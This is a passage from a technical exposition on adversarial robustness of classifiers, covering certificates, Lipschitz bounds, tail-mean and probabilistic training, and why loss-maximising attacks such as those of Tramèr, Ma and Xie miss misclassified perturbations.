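The certificate uses the signs of the J_j, not the value of the surrogate loss. If every J_j is positive, the true class scores higher than every wrong class throughout the ball, so A is empty. At radius 0.6 in the example, both J_j are 0.151, which proves robustness. The corresponding bound on the cross-entropy is 1.00, which is above log 2, so the loss bound alone could not prove robustness. Wong and Kolter use the loss bound for training, where lowering it tends to increase the J_j.

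If some J_j is negative, the ball may still contain no errors, because the enlarged set includes outputs that no perturbation produces. The table shows how much this matters for networks that Wong and Kolter trained with their bound. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and HAR contains smartphone recordings of human activity.

| Data set | ℓ∞ radius | Error without an attack | Error under projected gradient ascent | Share without a certificate |
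|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| HAR | 0.05 | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |

The true robust error lies between the last two columns. For MNIST, only 1.71 per cent of images remain undecided. The attack's errors show up in the predictions, and the certificates come from logit differences, so neither limit relies on an ordering of losses. For an MNIST network with ordinary training, however, the attack succeeds on 81.68 per cent of images and the method certifies none. Training the MNIST network with the bound also took about five hours on one graphics processor, between 100 and 1,000 times as long as ordinary training.

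### Certificates from the margin and a Lipschitz constant

Brau and colleagues describe a cheaper certificate, which needs only the logits at the original input and a limit on how fast they can change. A network is L-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm if moving the input by a distance r moves the vector of logits by at most L·r. The difference between two logits can then change by at most √2·L·r, because the worst case is a movement that raises one and lowers the other equally. No error can therefore lie closer to x than

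(z_y − largest z_j among the wrong classes j) / (√2 · L)

The numerator is the logit margin with its sign reversed. For a general ℓp norm, the factor √2 becomes 2^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The formula does not contain a surrogate loss, so it does not depend on whether higher loss means error.

In the three-class example, the true class leads by 1 at the original input. L is √2, because moving δ₁ by r changes two logits by r each. The certified radius is 1/(√2·√2) = 0.5, compared with 0.307 from the cross-entropy and a true radius of 0.707. The certified radius is smaller than the true one because the certificate allows the gap between any two logits to change as fast as L permits.

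A large lead also needs a small L to rule out misclassification over a useful distance. Brau and colleagues plot the lead around one CIFAR-10 image. In an ordinary network it falls from 10.2 to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07, while a Lipschitz-bounded network has a certified radius of about 0.24. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a valid L for many networks, but it is usually very large. Lipschitz-bounded networks are built to keep L small, for example by keeping the largest singular value of every weight matrix at or below 1, so that L is at most 1.

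Surrogate losses can also be used in training to widen the lead. The hinge loss max(0, √2·L·ε − lead) is zero exactly when the network has a certificate for radius ε at that input. Another loss subtracts √2·L·ε from the true logit before computing the cross-entropy. If the result is below log 2, the lead exceeds √2·L·ε and the certificate holds. With three or more classes, a higher result does not rule out a certificate, for the same reason that a high cross-entropy does not rule out a correct prediction. Both losses use only the original input, so training does not require searching the ball.

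The formula certifies that the prediction stays the same, which helps only if the prediction is correct. Certified robust accuracy therefore counts only inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least ε.

The guarantee also requires L to be a true upper bound. The power method, a common way to estimate a matrix's largest singular value, approaches that value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues also report that exploitable flaws were found through formal analysis in the reference implementation of GloRo, a method for training certifiable networks. In one demonstration, it certified a model on 98.42 per cent of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks found more adversarial examples within that radius than valid certificates would have allowed.

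## Using the highest losses to estimate the probability of misclassification

A certificate has to cover every perturbation in the ball, including those in regions so small that a random perturbation would almost never land there. Someone worried about sensor noise rather than an attacker may only need to know how likely an error is. Several training methods estimate this probability from the highest losses among random perturbations, so it matters whether the misclassified perturbations are the ones with the highest losses.

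### The probability that a random perturbation is safe

Let q be the probability that a perturbation drawn from a chosen distribution over the ball, such as the uniform one, is in A. The probabilistic robustness at x is 1 − q. In the square from the first section, q is 1/32, so the probabilistic robustness is about 0.969, even though the ball contains errors.

A tester can estimate q by counting errors among random perturbations, as Mu and Lim do, but the number of draws limits what this can detect. If q is 3 per cent, the image still has about a 20 per cent chance of passing a test that requires at least 99 correct predictions on 100 random perturbations.

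This method cannot estimate much smaller probabilities. Suppose the ball is an ℓ2 ball in 3,072 dimensions, and the decision boundary is flat and lies halfway between x and the ball's edge. The part of the ball beyond the boundary fits inside a ball with √0.75 times the radius, so q is at most 0.75 to the power of 1,536, which is less than 10⁻¹⁹⁰. Random sampling will practically never find such an error, although an attacker can find one in a few gradient steps. For this reason, Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, reject sampling in the ℓ2 ball and propose another measure of the size of A, called adversarial sparsity.

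For ℓ∞ perturbations, they consider only the corners of the box. They pick a random corner and a random order of the coordinates, then count how many coordinates, taken in that order, an attacker must be free to change to reach an adversarial corner. If a fraction q of the corners is adversarial and these corners are spread at random, the expected count lies between log₂(1/q)/4 and log₂(1/q) + 1.6. The expected count therefore grows only logarithmically as q shrinks, so it stays readable when q is tiny.

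Adversarial sparsity, unlike a count of errors, depends on the surrogate loss, because Olivier and Raj look for errors with projected gradient ascent restricted to part of the ball. The maximum condition is not enough here, because it can hold on the whole ball and fail on part of it, whereas the monotone loss condition holds on every part if it holds on the whole ball.

### The value at risk and the tail mean

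Two quantities from finance describe the highest losses. Let ρ be a share between 0 and 1.

- The value at risk at level ρ is the smallest number u such that at most a share ρ of the perturbations has a loss above u.
- The conditional value at risk at level ρ, or tail mean, is the average of the highest share ρ of the losses.

The value at risk is a quantile, so it doesn't depend on how high the losses above it are. The tail mean takes those losses into account, so it is never lower than the value at risk. The tail mean is the ordinary mean when ρ = 1, and it approaches the largest loss as ρ approaches 0 (ignoring losses that occur with probability zero).

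In the square, the share of perturbations for which δ₁ + δ₂ exceeds 2 − c is c²/8 for any c up to 2. This gives the following values for the cross-entropy:

| Level ρ | Value at risk | Tail mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| 10% | 0.52 | 0.65 |

The separating threshold in the square is log 2, about 0.69. The value at risk falls below this threshold once ρ exceeds q, which is 3.1 per cent. The tail mean falls below it only when ρ reaches about 7 per cent, because the high losses of the misclassified perturbations raise the average.

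### When the highest losses are the errors

Under the monotone loss condition, if a share q of the perturbations is adversarial, the highest share q of the losses belongs to the adversarial perturbations, up to ties. For a sample of n perturbations of which k are adversarial, the proof is short:

1. Rank the sample by loss and suppose that a safe perturbation s is among the top k.
2. Some adversarial perturbation a must then be outside the top k, so ℓ(s) ≥ ℓ(a).
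3. The condition requires ℓ(a) ≥ ℓ(s), so the two losses are equal.

A safe perturbation can therefore be among the k with the highest losses only if it ties with an adversarial one, and the strict version of the condition rules out such ties. The same holds for a continuous distribution, because a threshold separates the losses of safe and adversarial perturbations. The tail mean at level q is then the average loss of the adversarial perturbations.

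The ranking alone does not reveal q, because it does not show where the separating threshold lies.

Without the condition, the top of the ranking may contain no errors at all. Suppose a network has ten classes and the losses around one image are distributed as follows:

| Share of perturbations | Prediction | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | wrong | 0.8 |
| 20% | correct | 1.5 |
| 75% | correct | near 0 |

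Both 0.8 and 1.5 lie in the overlap range for ten classes, so either loss can belong to a correct or a wrong prediction.

The top 5 per cent of losses all equal 1.5, and the top 20 per cent all belong to safe perturbations. A method that trains on the top 5 per cent would therefore include no errors. Correcting every error by lowering its loss from 0.8 to zero would leave the tail mean at 5 per cent unchanged at 1.5, whereas lowering the safe losses from 1.5 to 1.2 would reduce it to 1.2 without correcting any errors.

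### Training on the tail of the losses

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, introduced an objective that tolerates a small share of errors around each input. They argue that adversarial training pays too much for rare perturbations. With the 0-1 loss, their objective is

minimise over θ the share of examples (x, y) for which q > ρ

An image counts as a failure only if the share q of its perturbations that cause an error is greater than ρ. For other losses, the objective is to minimise the average over examples of the value at risk at level ρ. The two versions agree for the 0-1 loss, because its value at risk is 1 if q > ρ and 0 otherwise.

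The geometry of high-dimensional balls supports the argument about rare perturbations. For two Gaussian classes and an ℓ2 ball in d dimensions, Robey and colleagues compare the probabilistically robust error of the best linear classifier under their objective with the ordinary error of the most accurate classifier. The gap between these errors shrinks in proportion to 1/√d for any fixed ρ above zero, but does not vanish at ρ = 0. In high dimensions, tolerating even a tiny share of errors removes most of the gap because almost none of the ball's volume lies near its edge in any one direction.

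The value at risk is hard to minimise because it is not convex in the losses. With three equally likely perturbations and ρ = 1/3, the value at risk is the second-highest loss. It is 0 for the losses (3, 0, 0) and for (0, 3, 0), but 1.5 for their average, (1.5, 1.5, 0). A convex function cannot be higher at the average of two points than at both points. The tail mean is 3, 3 and 1.5 for these three sets of losses, which is consistent with convexity.

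Robey and colleagues therefore replace the value at risk with the tail mean, which is its tightest convex upper bound. The tail mean also has a convenient formula:

tail mean = the minimum over α of [ α + (1/ρ) · the average of max(ℓ(δ) − α, 0) ]

The value at risk is a minimising α. Each training step uses this as follows:

1. Draw random perturbations of each image and compute their losses.
2. Raise α if more than a share ρ of the losses is at least α, and lower it if the share is smaller. Repeat a few times with new draws.
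3. Update the weights to lower the losses that exceed α.

The inner problem is convex in α for any network, unlike the search for the largest loss in the ball. But the third step uses only the highest losses, so it corrects errors only if their losses are among the highest. In the ten-class example with ρ = 5%, α settles near 1.5 and the errors do not affect the update.

The estimate is also hard to make precise. In *It Begins with a Boundary*, Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023) drew 20 perturbations at a time in later runs of the method. On average, only 0.2 of those 20 come from the top 1 per cent.

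Robey and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10 with uniform perturbations of up to 8/255. Their main measure is the share of test images for which at least 99 of 100 random perturbations are classified correctly.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under projected gradient ascent | At least 99% of perturbations correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
| Adversarial | 84.38% | 47.07% | 82.32% |
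| Tail mean | 93.82% | 0.71% | 88.55% |

Training on the tail mean did best on the measure it was designed for and kept almost all of the clean accuracy, but it gave no protection against an attacker. The advantage may not be easy to reproduce. When Bungert and colleagues reran the method with the original code and hyperparameters at four values of ρ, the figures in the last column ranged from 70.0 to 81.6 per cent.

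### Misclassified inputs with mostly correct neighbours

Bungert and colleagues also found a flaw in the original objective. It depends only on random perturbations of x, so a misclassified image incurs no loss if at most a share ρ of its perturbations is misclassified. In the simplest case, a network predicts the right class throughout a ball except in a thin spike that reaches the centre. The original image, which lies at the centre, is then misclassified but incurs no loss.

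For the 0-1 loss, the tail mean at level ρ is min(q/ρ, 1). This agrees with the top-q result because the 0-1 loss satisfies the monotone loss condition. If q is below ρ, the highest-loss fraction ρ of perturbations contains all the errors, which make up q/ρ of it. At ρ = 1 the formula gives the error rate under random noise, and it approaches zero as ρ grows beyond 1. No value of ρ gives the ordinary error rate, so the objective fails to interpolate between ordinary and adversarial training, which its designers intended it to do.

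The proposed repair is to use the larger of the loss at the original input and the tail mean for each image. A misclassified image then always incurs a loss, and the objective does approach the ordinary error rate as ρ grows.

To see whether the flaw occurs in practice, Bungert and colleagues took every CIFAR-10 image that a trained network misclassified and drew 100 perturbations of each. For the vast majority of these images, the network misclassified all 100 perturbations. But for some it classified most of the perturbations correctly, and the repaired objective did not clearly reduce the number of such images. They attribute this to the use of a small sample in place of the true tail mean. Clean accuracy under the two objectives differed by at most about one percentage point.

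### What a loss floor guarantees without the ordering

The tail mean supports one conclusion even if the highest losses belong to safe perturbations. With cross-entropy, every error has a loss of at least log 2. If the tail mean at level ρ is below log 2, the error probability is at most ρ:

1. Suppose instead that q is greater than ρ.
2. More than a share ρ of the perturbations then has a loss of at least log 2.
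3. The highest share ρ of the losses therefore averages at least log 2, which contradicts the assumption.

In the square, the tail mean at 10 per cent is 0.65, which is below log 2, so the error probability is at most 10 per cent. The value at risk gives a tighter bound of 3.1 per cent, since it is below log 2 at any level above that.

The converse fails for two reasons. Safe perturbations can have high losses, as in the ten-class example, where the tail mean stays above log 2 until ρ reaches 49 per cent although q is only 5 per cent. Errors can also have losses far above log 2. If 1 per cent of the perturbations are errors with a loss of 5 and the rest have no loss, the tail mean at 5 per cent is 1, which is still above log 2. The monotone loss condition holds in this example, so it does not make the converse true for the tail mean.

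A slightly longer argument gives a sharper bound. If q is at most ρ, the errors contribute at least q · log 2 to the total loss in the top share ρ, and that total is ρ times the tail mean. It follows that

q ≤ ρ · (tail mean at level ρ) / log 2

For the square at 10 per cent, this lowers the limit from 10 to 9.4 per cent. These bounds apply to the true tail mean, so anyone who estimates it from a sample also needs to allow for sampling error.

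### The bound in Probabilistic Adversarial Training

At ρ = 1, the last formula bounds the error probability by the mean loss divided by log 2. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, prove essentially this bound, although its published form looks quite different. They draw perturbed images from a "distance" distribution, which is concentrated around the original image. They also define a "victim" distribution, whose density at each image is proportional to exp(c₂ · loss) for a positive constant c₂. Their Theorem 2 states that

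probabilistic robustness ≥ 1 − (log Z − H − KL) / γ*

Here Z is the constant that makes the victim density integrate to 1, H is the entropy of the distance distribution, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the distance distribution from the victim distribution. The number γ* is the greatest lower bound on the scaled loss, c₂ · loss, over all misclassified images, so it is a loss floor for the scaled loss.

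The proof has four steps:

1. Writing out the divergence gives KL = log Z − H − c₂ · mean loss, where the mean is over the distance distribution. The numerator in the theorem is therefore just c₂ · mean loss.
2. The loss is never negative, so the mean is at least the part that comes from errors.
3. Every error has a scaled loss of at least γ*, so c₂ · mean loss ≥ γ* · q.
4. Dividing by γ* gives the bound on q.

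The last three steps are Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can reach a given value when its mean is known. These steps do not compare misclassified perturbations with safe ones, so the theorem does not need the monotone loss condition.

Zhang and colleagues assume that γ* is positive. With cross-entropy this is always true, because γ* is at least c₂ · log 2. The constant c₂ then cancels:

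error probability ≤ mean loss / log 2

For example, a mean loss of 0.07 gives an error probability of at most 0.07/0.693, or about 0.10. Using log 2, which is the same for every network, also removes a complication in the original argument. Zhang and colleagues treat γ* as a fixed scaling factor when they turn the bound into a training objective, but it depends on the network's weights and can change during training.

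Safe perturbations loosen the bound because they add to the mean loss without adding to the error probability. In the ten-class example, the mean loss is 0.05 · 0.8 + 0.20 · 1.5 = 0.34, so the bound is 49 per cent. The errors contribute only 0.04 of this loss, so removing them all would lower the bound only to 43 per cent, although the true error probability would then be zero.

The monotone loss condition limits this effect but does not remove it. In the square, where the condition holds and no safe loss reaches log 2, the mean loss is 0.252, so the bound is 36 per cent, while the true probability of misclassification is 3.1 per cent. The bound is loose because most of the square is safe, and even moderate losses there raise the mean.

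### From the bound to a training method

The numerator is proportional to the mean loss, so maximising the bound with log 2 in place of γ* means training on random perturbations. Zhang and colleagues estimate the gradient less directly. They generate high-loss images with 100 steps of noisy gradient ascent that also pulls towards the original image, then weight each one by exp(−c₂ · loss) to correct for oversampling high losses. They prove that the result converges to the gradient of the mean loss under the distance distribution as the number of samples per image grows.

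The version used in practice draws one perturbation per image and replaces c₂ = 0.42 in the weights with 0.001, because the larger value would put almost all of the weight on the easiest images. With 0.001, a perturbation with a loss of 5 has a weight only 0.5 per cent below that of one with no loss. The correction almost disappears, so the network trains on high-loss images much as in adversarial training. The corresponding objective for each image is (1/λ) · log(the mean of exp(λ · loss)) with λ = 0.419. This is never below the mean loss, so it still bounds the error probability, but less tightly. In the ten-class example, the bound rises from 49 to 61 per cent.

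The experiments used two datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes), and two networks, ResNet-18 and the larger WRN-50-2, each trained for 100 epochs. The adversarial training baselines used perturbations of up to 8/255, about 0.03. Zhang and colleagues estimated probabilistic robustness from 100 perturbations per image at scales from 0.1 to 0.2, three to six times as large. The table gives the results at 0.2 and the accuracy under projected gradient ascent at 8/255.

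| Data and network | Probabilistic robustness, new method | Probabilistic robustness, best baseline | Accuracy under attack, new method | Accuracy under attack, standard adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 80.62% | 78.77% | 32.53% | 45.80% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-50-2 | 82.19% | 81.93% | 31.94% | 46.54% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 59.78% | 56.24% | 17.50% | 22.48% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | 67.12% | 66.51% | 17.26% | 24.04% |

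The new method has the highest probabilistic robustness in every row, but at a scale of 0.1 its lead is at most 0.32 percentage points. The loss of accuracy under attack is between 5 and 15 points, though Zhang and colleagues describe it as nominal.

The paper credits part of the gain to the weights. Removing them lowered probabilistic robustness on CIFAR-100 from 67.12 to 63.98 per cent with WRN-50-2, but left it almost unchanged with ResNet-18 (59.78 against 59.83 per cent). A gain of three points is surprising given how little the weights vary. The paper gives a single figure for each setting, so chance differences between training runs could explain that gain.

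### Which training methods raise probabilistic robustness

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared 13 training methods on seven data sets, using 229 trained networks. They conclude that adversarial training usually raises probabilistic robustness more than methods designed for that purpose, and cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods.

Adversarial training should help because the largest loss in the ball is at least as high as the tail mean at every level, so training that actually lowers the largest loss also limits the tail mean. The reverse does not hold, because the tail mean can be low even when a few losses are very high.

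The size of the advantage depends on which images are counted. PRBench computes probabilistic robustness only over images that the network classifies correctly without a perturbation, which favours networks with low clean accuracy. Multiplying by the clean accuracy gives the share of all test images that are classified correctly without a perturbation and also pass the robustness test. The table gives this share for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. An image passes at radius 0.03 if the network classifies at least 99 per cent of its random perturbations correctly.

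| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Pass, among correct images | Pass, among all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0% | 89.82% | 85.2% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0% | 94.90% | 89.4% |
| Tail mean | 89.91% | 0% | 92.56% | 83.2% |
| Adversarial | 83.83% | 46.34% | 98.01% | 82.2% |

Adversarial training ranks first among correctly classified images but last among all images, where plain training on uniform noise ranks first. The choice of images also explains much of the disagreement with Robey and colleagues, who count all test images. Dividing their figures by clean accuracy gives 97.6 per cent for adversarial training and 94.4 per cent for the tail mean, which reverses their ranking.

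PRBench leaves out misclassified images so that a network gets no credit for being consistently wrong. But the measure of Robey and colleagues compares each prediction with the true label, so it already counts a consistently misclassified image as a failure, and leaving the image out removes that failure from the score.

Adversarial training has a clearer advantage at larger radii. At 0.12, about four times the radius used in training, 94.85 per cent of random perturbations of correctly classified images are safe for the adversarially trained network, against 70.48 per cent for the one trained on uniform noise. Over all images, the figures are 79.5 and 66.4 per cent, so the ranking no longer depends on whether misclassified images are included.

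The methods also differ in training time and in how well their results carry over to new images. One epoch took 3 seconds with uniform noise, 30 with adversarial training and 61 with the tail mean. Probabilistic robustness at radius 0.03 was 11.4 points lower on test images than on training images after adversarial training, compared with 4.8 points for uniform noise and 3.9 for the tail mean.

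## What attack experiments show about the condition in trained networks

An attack that maximises a loss can miss an adversarial perturbation in two ways. In a ranking failure, some safe perturbation has a higher loss than the adversarial one, so the attack selects the safe one. In a search failure, the adversarial perturbation has the higher loss, but the search stops before reaching it. Only a ranking failure violates the monotone loss condition, but both make the network look more robust than it is.

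### Telling the two failures apart

Suppose an attack on an image returns a safe perturbation r, and a different attack finds an adversarial perturbation a in the same ball. The first attack's loss ℓ at the two points shows what went wrong:

- If ℓ(r) > ℓ(a), the pair violates the condition.
- If ℓ(r) < ℓ(a), the search failed, because the ball contains a higher loss than the one it returned.

In the three-class linear example, cross-entropy is 0.970 at the safe perturbation r = (0, 0.8) and 0.920 at the adversarial perturbation a = (0.566, 0.566). This is a ranking failure because the safe perturbation has more loss. In a deep network, the search may also have failed, because another adversarial perturbation could have more loss than r. Finding that ℓ(r) < ℓ(a) does not prove that the condition holds, since other pairs in the ball may violate it.

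Evaluations usually report only robust accuracy, not the losses at r and a, so readers have to infer the cause from how two attacks differ.

| Comparison | Likely reason for a difference |
|---|---|
| Same loss, better search | search failure |
| Same search, two losses that both satisfy the condition | search failure |
| Same search, cross-entropy against a margin loss | either |
| Cross-entropy misses a known error of a two-class network | search failure |

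The first row is not quite conclusive, because an attack that checks the prediction at every step can find a misclassified perturbation with less loss than a safe one it has already visited.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) describes a test that fits the last row. The test builds a two-class classifier around each test image, using the original network's features and points sampled inside the ball and on its edge. It then compares the attack's success rate with that of a random attack. Two-class cross-entropy satisfies the condition, so if an attack that tries to maximise this loss misses an error, the failure comes from the search.

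### When the gradient misleads the search

A large gap between attack success rates with cross-entropy and with a margin loss can have causes other than a ranking failure. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all thirteen published defences they examined. For one of these, a detector of adversarial inputs, the original evaluation reported that projected gradient ascent at a radius of 0.1 succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time with cross-entropy and over 32 per cent with the logit margin. Success rates with the two losses typically differ by a few percentage points or less, so Tramèr and colleagues inspected the code.

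Tramèr and colleagues found that the code left out the sign step. The standard ℓ∞ method moves every coordinate by a fixed amount, however small the gradient, but this code moved each coordinate in proportion to its gradient. The cross-entropy gradient is often 10⁻⁵ or smaller when the network is confident, and can reach 1 when the top two classes nearly tie. The margin's gradient tends to vary by no more than a factor of ten. With a step size of 0.01, 100 steps along a gradient of 10⁻⁵ move a coordinate by only 10⁻⁵, a ten-thousandth of the radius. Tramèr and colleagues therefore attribute the gap in success rates to gradient size. A smaller ranking effect could still exist, but it can't be detected from these success rates.

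Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, point out that taking the sign of the cross-entropy gradient no longer helps once every entry has shrunk below numerical precision, about 10⁻⁸ in single precision. They studied targeted attacks, where the gradient vanishes only after the attack has succeeded. In an untargeted attack, it can vanish at the start, when the network is confident in the true class.

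*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that rescaling the logits of text classifiers, which made them far more or far less confident without changing any predicted class, also made them appear more robust under attack. The classifiers labelled film reviews from the Rotten Tomatoes data set as positive or negative. With two classes, multiplying the logits by a positive constant cannot change how cross-entropy orders the perturbations. Apart from rounding, the apparent gain in robustness is therefore entirely due to search failures.

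Tramèr and colleagues also broke two defences by improving the search. One used an activation function that keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, which makes the loss jump after tiny changes to the input. Its designers had reported CIFAR-10 accuracies under attack of 13.1 per cent with ordinary training and 50.0 per cent with adversarial training, at a radius of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues still maximised cross-entropy but averaged its gradient over 20,000 random perturbations at each step, which reduced the accuracies to 0 and 0.16 per cent.

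The other defence was an ensemble of networks trained to differ from each other, tested on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.01. Tripling the step size cut its accuracy from 48 to 26 per cent. Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 250 cut it to 10 per cent, and repeating the attack three times cut it to 7. An attack that moves along the decision boundary then reduced it to zero. Those last 7 points could involve either kind of failure, because that attack follows a different objective.

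### Attack losses that prefer safe perturbations

Ranking failures also occur in published evaluations. Tramèr and colleagues warn against using losses for which an attack can fail even if its optimiser always finds the maximum. Such losses violate the maximum condition.

A clear example of the condition failing is an attack on a defence with one detector per class. The defence predicts the class whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the input if that score is too low. The original attack maximised the highest score among the wrong classes. Raising all scores equally increases this loss but leaves the prediction unchanged. If the first class is the true one, scores of (5, 4, 3) give a correct prediction with a loss of 4, while (1, 1.5, 0) give a wrong prediction with a loss of 1.5.

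Tramèr and colleagues instead maximised the gap between a chosen wrong class and its strongest rival until the chosen class had the highest score, then raised that score further to avoid rejection. They repeated this for every wrong class. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, robust accuracy fell from 55 to 37 per cent. The new attack corrected the loss ordering but also ran nine searches per image, so the incorrect loss ordering may explain only part of the 18-point drop.

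A loss that misorders perturbations can still produce a strong attack. Another of the defences takes a majority vote among three networks that store numbers at different precisions. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' probabilities and maximised the cross-entropy of the average, although they knew the average can disagree with the vote. Suppose the classes are cat and dog, and the correct class is cat. If the networks give cat probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0, the vote is correct but the loss is 1.08. If they give 1, 0.45 and 0.45, the vote is wrong but the loss is only 0.46. The attack still reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 1.5 per cent at a radius of 0.031. A misordered pair harms an attack only if the search ends at the safe perturbation without having found a misclassified one.

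### Imbalanced gradients

A loss that satisfies the condition can also lead a search away from every error. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes how this happens with the logit margin. The margin's gradient is the sum of two terms, one that raises the strongest wrong logit and one that lowers the true logit. If the terms point in opposite directions, the search follows the larger one, even when only the smaller one leads to an error.

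Their toy example has a single input, two classes and allowed changes from −2 to 2. They present it as a graph. The values below are from invented piecewise linear logits that behave the same way.

| δ | True logit | Wrong logit | Logit margin | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | wrong |
| −1 | 3 | 1 | −2 | correct |
| 0 | 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 | correct |
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | correct |

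From δ = 0, moving right lowers the true logit by 1 per unit and the wrong logit by 0.5, so the margin rises. Gradient ascent therefore moves right and ends at δ = 2, where the prediction is correct. The errors are at the other end, from −2 to −5/3. With two classes, cross-entropy increases with the margin, so gradient ascent on it also ends at δ = 2.

An attack that maximises only the wrong logit moves left and finds the error at −2. However, this loss does not satisfy the condition for every network. For example, it gives the correctly classified logits (5, 4) a higher loss than the misclassified logits (1, 2). Correct ordering is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an attack to succeed.

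Ma and colleagues used this observation to build an attack called Margin Decomposition. It maximises only one of the two terms for the first 20 of its 100 steps, then the full margin for the remaining 80. They tested it on 17 defences trained on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255. The table gives the accuracy of five of these defences under different attacks.

| Defence | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | Margin Decomposition | AutoAttack |
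|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 45.32% | 51.49% | 44.70% | 44.45% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 73.12% | 45.07% | 36.46% |
| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 69.56% | 42.16% | 36.65% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.20% | 61.50% | 39.39% | 36.61% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.61% | 60.68% | 39.91% | 34.19% |

For the last four defences, the margin attack misses errors on more than 20 per cent of the test images. The logit margin satisfies the condition for every network, so these misses are all search failures. Cross-entropy may also misorder some perturbations around these images, but accuracy under the cross-entropy attack is within 0.3 points of accuracy under the margin attack, so there is no sign that misordering made the attack weaker.

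In the first row, the margin attack finds fewer errors than cross-entropy. Ma and colleagues report five restarts for the cross-entropy attack but mention none for the margin attack, so the restarts may explain the whole difference. Margin Decomposition also uses larger initial steps than the cross-entropy attack, so splitting the margin may not be the only reason for its advantage.

Ma and colleagues identify label smoothing, which trains a network to spread part of its probability evenly over the classes, as one cause of imbalanced gradients. Adding it to standard adversarial training raised accuracy under the cross-entropy attack from 45.32 to 51.15 per cent but did not make the network more robust, since accuracy under the Margin Decomposition attack fell from 44.70 to 44.54 per cent.

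Ranking failures could have contributed to this result. Ma and colleagues used a smoothing strength of 0.5, so even an ideal output gives the true class only about half the probability and divides the rest among the other classes. The cross-entropy of such an output is about 0.6 to 0.7, close to the lower end of the overlap range. A perturbation that lowers the true class's probability a little further can be safe and still have more loss than some misclassified ones. Attacking the same networks with the logit margin would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

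### Cross-entropy and margin losses under the same search

Robey and colleagues tested their BETA attack, which maximises the margin of each wrong class in turn, on nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks of 2023. With perturbations limited to 8/255, 30 steps per class and no restarts, it left accuracy only 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher than AutoAttack did. A simple search on a correctly ordered loss therefore finds nearly all the errors AutoAttack finds. But a targeted attack with automatic step sizes, also limited to 30 steps, did at least as well on all nine networks, so the result does not show that BETA's loss is the best.

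BETA also found more errors than a cross-entropy attack on three smaller networks, each trained with a different method. Accuracy was 43.6 to 44.8 per cent under ten-step BETA and 45.9 to 48.4 per cent under 40-step projected gradient ascent on cross-entropy. But BETA ran ten steps for each of nine wrong classes, or 90 in total, so its longer search may explain some of the gap, as well as its different loss.

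Xie and colleagues separated the two factors by running the same search with several losses. The search took 100 steps and set its step sizes automatically. The table gives differences in robust accuracy, in percentage points, calculated from their results. A positive difference means the search found more errors with the second loss.

| Data set | Classes | Networks | Cross-entropy minus logit margin | Logit margin minus probability margin |
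|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10 | 0.80 to 5.31 | 0.06 to 0.65 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 8 | 1.18 to 4.46 | 0.29 to 0.88 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 11 | −0.44 to 7.68 | 0.38 to 1.78 |

The logit margin and the probability margin both satisfy the condition, so the last column shows only search effects. The probability margin did better on every network. Xie and colleagues attribute its advantage to its gradient, which depends on all the logits rather than only two.

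The comparison with cross-entropy could reflect either kind of failure. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the logit margin always found more errors than cross-entropy, as it would if cross-entropy misordered some perturbations. But cross-entropy found more errors on six of the eleven ImageNet networks. The overlap range is widest with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the logit margin should have had its clearest advantage there if misordering were the main cause. One possible explanation is that these networks give most classes almost no probability, which narrows the range of ambiguous losses.

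Search effects are also large enough to make the comparison hard to interpret. On ten of the eleven ImageNet networks, switching between the two margins changed accuracy by 1.3 to 1.8 points, while switching from cross-entropy to the logit margin changed it by at most about 1 point. The 7.68-point gap comes from the remaining network, which combines the outputs of several classifiers, as does the CIFAR-10 network with the 5.31-point gap. Such networks are good places to look for ranking failures, although mixing classifiers can also distort the gradient.

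Xie and colleagues then used the probability margin in a two-stage attack modelled on Margin Decomposition. On the ten CIFAR-10 networks, the attack's results were within 0.4 points of AutoAttack's, and it took about 3 per cent of the running time.

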